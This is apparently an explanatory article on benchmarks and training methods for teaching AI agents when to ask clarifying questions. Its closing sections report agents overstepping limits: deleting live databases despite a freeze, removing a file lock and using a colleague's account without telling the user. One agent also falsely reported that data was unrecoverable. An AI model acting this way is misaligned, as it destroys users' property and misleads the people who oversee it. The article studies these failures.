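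The agent can put questions to a simulated expert, which gives the missing detail if the question targets one of the gaps and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". Two figures describe how well it asks. *Precision* is the share of its questions that hit a gap, and *recall* is the share of gaps that it asks about. The benchmark combines them as:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

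An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80 percent recall but only 8 percent precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5 percent.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Tasks solved in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 53% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 50% | 42% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% | 49% | 44% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 48% | 43% | 20% |
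| Kimi K2.6 | 62% | 29% | 40% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 25% | 34% | 9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 56% | 18% | 28% | 4% |

The four models that Trinh and colleagues also tested with complete information solved 67 to 91 percent of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of work. The agents were allowed to ask for missing information, so a lack of permission doesn't explain their failures without it. Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, says the prompt tells every agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask when it can't resolve something itself.

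The drop in tasks solved makes the models look worse at asking than they are, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass and a typical database task has four. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 percent of the gaps in these tasks. If it found each one independently, it would find all four in 14 percent of attempts, and at least once in three attempts on 36 percent of tasks. It actually solved 39 percent.

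The results also go out of date quickly. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had the same precision, but GPT-5.5 found twice as many gaps. Its success rate on software repairs was 32 percent, up from 1 percent.

Ask-F1 creates some odd incentives. The simulated expert fills at most one gap per question, so an agent that sends a combined question, which is easier on a busy user, has to ask again for the rest. Ask-F1 also counts every gap equally, although by the value of information, a question about a permanent deletion should count for more than one about a date format.

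Trinh and colleagues argue that Claude Opus 4.6 often notices that it is stuck and submits an answer anyway. Their main figure, that this happened in 45 percent of one class of failures on database tasks, comes from runs in which the model had nobody to ask. With an expert available, the share was still 40 percent. Each percentage is based on only 20 failures, so the pattern needs a larger test. If it is confirmed, such a model needs a different remedy from one that never notices it is stuck.

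### Recognising what is missing

A model that knows how to do a task may still fail to identify what information it lacks. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested this with problems that were each missing one fact needed for the solution, and models had to pick the right question from a list. Models from 2024 and early 2025 did well on school mathematics, with the best above 90 percent, but the highest score was 50 percent on logic puzzles and 47 percent on planning how to move stacked blocks. A simple search program that looked ten steps deep scored 99.8 percent on the logic puzzles and 93.9 percent on the planning problems.

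The results for logic barely changed when the test was restricted to puzzles that a model could solve when given all the facts. The models could use the missing fact but couldn't work out which fact they needed. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

Models that work with images show a similar weakness. The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* describes ProactiveBench, a benchmark in which a model may need to ask someone to move an obstacle or improve a picture. On one set of images, average accuracy fell from 98.3 percent when the objects were visible to 8.2 percent when blocks hid them. Some models seemed to ask for help more readily, but they chose senseless requests just as readily, such as rewinding the video during a task about a sketch. A model may therefore ask often because it readily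 takes any action, sensible or not.

DiscoBench tests whether research agents notice, partway through a chain of searches, that a description fits more than one person or thing. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching, they fail at asking* reports that the best of eleven models answered 43.1 percent of the questions correctly when the prompt contained no warning of ambiguity. Repeated searching often did worse than guessing, because it can't reveal which one the user meant.

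### Newer models that have orders to ask

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models. It turns 100 real freelance software jobs, each of which paid at least $4,000, into tasks with incomplete requests. The agent can first question a simulated client without limit, then must build the software without further help. Its instructions require it to clarify the important details, so the benchmark measures how well models ask questions, not whether they would ask unprompted.

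GPT-6 Astra delivered working software in 67 percent of the jobs, Claude Opus 5 in 63 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 in 60 percent. Li and colleagues also measured what the questions contributed for two smaller models.

| Model | Could not ask | Asked first | Had all requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking recovered 62 percent of the gap for the first model and 52 percent for the second. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 51 jobs after asking. By these figures, about half of those failures came from missing or misunderstood information, and the other half from difficulty building the software. Misunderstanding played a small part, since models later misdescribed a hidden requirement 3 to 6 percent of the time when the client had fully disclosed it.

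The original conversations between clients and freelancers support asking early. On average, 69 percent of the requirements that came out after the first request did so in the first quarter of the conversation.

### When the user doesn't know either

All of these tests assume that somebody knows the answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 recorded sessions between people and coding agents. It found that 56 percent of the first instructions left out something the job turned out to need. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52 percent could have been inferred from the project itself.

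Their example is a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. The payment records show that most timed-out payments have already gone through, so a retry would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this and would say yes if the agent asked "Should I retry failed payments?", so the agent has to read the records.

Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind. Each has five requirements, and the instruction covers at most two of them. The agent can discover the rest from files or experiments. Eight leading models had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the incomplete instruction than with a complete specification, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the smallest drop. The models could submit their work up to four times, and the simulated user described a visible problem after a failed attempt, but this didn't close the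 gap. Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence, instead of carrying it out literally, recovered 16 to 34 points on a score for the share of requirements met. In most failures, the agent fixed only the one case the user mentioned, never opened the decisive record, or ignored evidence in its own test output.

For the folder agent, this means opening the files before asking about them. A user who has forgotten the contract will say she doesn't need anything in the folder. If the agent has found the contract, it can ask about that file by name and so ask a better question than any it could have asked at the start.

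### Why training discourages questions

Developers usually train language models partly on people's choices between two replies to the same message. These raters see the conversation only as far as the replies, so a complete answer looks more useful to them than a question, whose benefit comes later.

In the folder example, training the agent on scores for its first reply alone teaches it to delete rather than ask. A rater who scores only that reply would give a question 0, since the folder is still full, and would give deletion an average of 7.0. If the rater waited for the user's answer and the action that followed, the question would score 9.6, or 8.6 after subtracting the user's effort in answering.

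Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that this is probably why models tend to assume one reading of an ambiguous request, though they do not claim to have proved it. Trinh and colleagues point out a related flaw in training on finished tasks. An agent that correctly guesses a missing detail gets the same reward as one that asked, so the score does not discourage guessing.

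### Scoring a question by what follows it

To fix this, Zhang, Knox and Choi simulate the next part of the conversation. For each possible meaning of a request, a simulated user answers the model's question, and the model then gives its final answer. They score the question for training by how good those final answers are. On ambiguous factual questions, this training improved a combined measure of accuracy and completeness by 5 percent over ordinary preference training.

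*CollabLLM* (2025) extends the idea to longer conversations, such as writing a document together. It scores each reply by simulating several possible continuations and estimating how much the reply helps in the end. Task performance was on average 18.5 percent higher than with the comparison methods. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6 percent and time spent fell by 10.4 percent. The time saving suggests that the model's questions didn't simply move work onto the user.

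Neither experiment involved an agent that could do permanent damage. Both trained the model with a simulated user, and if that user is more patient or better informed than real users, the model will learn to ask too many questions.

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, on 120 of their tasks at a time and rewarded its questions directly. The model gained 0.3 for each question that found a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it received a bonus equal to the share of gaps it had found. The trained model asked better questions and solved more of the 30 tasks held out for testing. Training on database queries also helped with software repairs, and vice versa.

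The transfer is good evidence that the model learned something more general than a list of typical database questions. But the reward favors asking questions. Even without the final bonus, a question raises the expected reward whenever it has more than a one-in-four chance of addressing a gap in the instruction, regardless of the stakes. And because every training task had at least three gaps, the experiment doesn't show whether the model would refrain from asking when the instruction was complete.

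In the image experiments, the researchers set the reward for a correct answer above the reward for asking, so asking benefited a model only when it couldn't answer. The Decoder reports that two small models trained on about 27,000 examples reached 37.4 and 38.6 percent accuracy, compared with 34.0 percent for o4-mini, a much stronger model without this training. This ordering of rewards reflects the value of information better than a fixed reward for each good question, though it ignores how much harm a wrong answer would do.

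### Leaving the decision to something outside the model

A designer can also move part of the decision about whether to ask outside the language model. For example, Min, Wu and colleagues trained a separate program to allocate a limited number of help requests. REVOIR needs no training and compares the value of asking with the value of acting at each turn.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) takes a middle course by giving the model explicit probabilities for the things it is unsure of and letting it choose whether to act or gather more information. The model made better decisions on search and coding problems with these probabilities than without them, and the advantage remained when both versions were trained further with reinforcement learning. The method addresses gathering information in general, so the results provide little evidence about when to interrupt a person.

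AssistanceZero, the assistant for the Minecraft building game, departs furthest from ordinary training. A neural network predicts what the person will do next and what they are trying to build, and a planning algorithm searches for actions that do well across those possibilities. The assistant acts only where it is confident, but it doesn't ask questions in words. In a study, it reduced the number of building actions people needed to take. This is the clearest case of an assistance game working at scale, but the researchers had to supply a simulated world and a model of how people build. No comparable model exists for everything a user might want done on a computer.

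### What developers tell their models

Developers also give their models written guidance on when to ask. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that stopping to wait for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task. It advises the model to find a way to ask while it keeps working, or to make its choices clear and reversible. It says that pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. OpenAI's Model Spec likewise tells models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of a question. They may proceed on stated assumptions when little is at stake, but should take more care with side effects that are hard to reverse.

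This is close to what the theory recommends, because a question is worth more when a wrong guess would do more harm.

Tests suggest that agents don't follow this part of the guidance reliably. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting an old branch of a project or clearing a storage area. It used 32 versions of each of 69 jobs, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it named the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared live system. The system stayed the same, so any difference in behaviour came from the wording.

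Agents changed the wrong object or did more than the job required in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which they acted, depending on the agent and model. Vague targets such as "the old one" caused most of the changes to the wrong object. Warnings that a mistake could spread barely reduced how often agents went ahead.

Those percentages don't estimate how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary use, because only one version in 32 was fully explicit and contained. The agents also weren't required to confirm their actions, although they could still have stopped to ask. The agents' weak response to higher stakes is the more important finding, since it doesn't depend on how common vague instructions are.

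Records of actual use look more reassuring. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that on the most complex tasks its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. About 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through the company's API appeared irreversible. But these figures don't show whether the agent paused at the right points or how many of the irreversible actions the user wanted. Nobody has published a large sample of real sessions in which independent reviewers judged whether each question was necessary and which necessary questions the agent failed to ask.

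### Doubt about the goal, or disregard of it

An agent can take a destructive action because it misunderstood what the user wanted, or despite having been told not to. Asking more questions helps only in the first case.

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using the agent to build an application. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. By his account, Lemkin had ordered a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. Those instructions left no ambiguity for a question to resolve. A technical barrier between the agent and the live database would have prevented the deletion.

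The PocketOS case of 2026 is harder to classify. According to Ji and colleagues, an agent in the coding tool Cursor was reportedly working in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing, when it deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. This disrupted car-rental businesses that relied on the system. They attribute the deletion to an instruction that did not enforce the intended scope. If the agent was unsure which environment it was changing, it should have asked. If it was confident and wrong, it would have seen almost no value in asking, so a better rule for when to ask would not have helped. A permission that covered only the staging environment would have protected the database in either case.

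Both kinds of failure appear in controlled tests. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes an agent that found a file locked against editing, removed the lock, made its edit and continued for sixty more messages without telling the user or restoring the lock. The agent presented each step as a routine repair. It may not have known why the lock was there, and a short question would have settled that. In another session, an agent used a colleague's account to submit a change. When the simulated user objected, the agent noted that withdrawing the change would mean using that account again, then withdrew it without asking. This agent had recognised the problem, and the right person to ask was already in the conversation.

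Stating the limits in the instruction can greatly reduce how often agents go beyond their task. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code never did so when the prompt declared what the user consented to, but did in 17.1 percent of the same scenarios without that declaration. The rate also depended on which agent program ran the model, ranging from 1.1 to 27.7 percent of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was lowest in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and higher in three programs with more permissive defaults.

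However, asking before continuing does not give complete protection. *SNARE* (2026) tested agents on harmless requests in situations designed to elicit unauthorised actions, and the agents took such actions in about one case in five. The rate ranged from 4.8 percent for Gemini CLI running the model GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2 percent for OpenHands running GLM-5. The program's defaults and the model's behaviour evidently interact, so a safe result for one pairing doesn't carry over to another.
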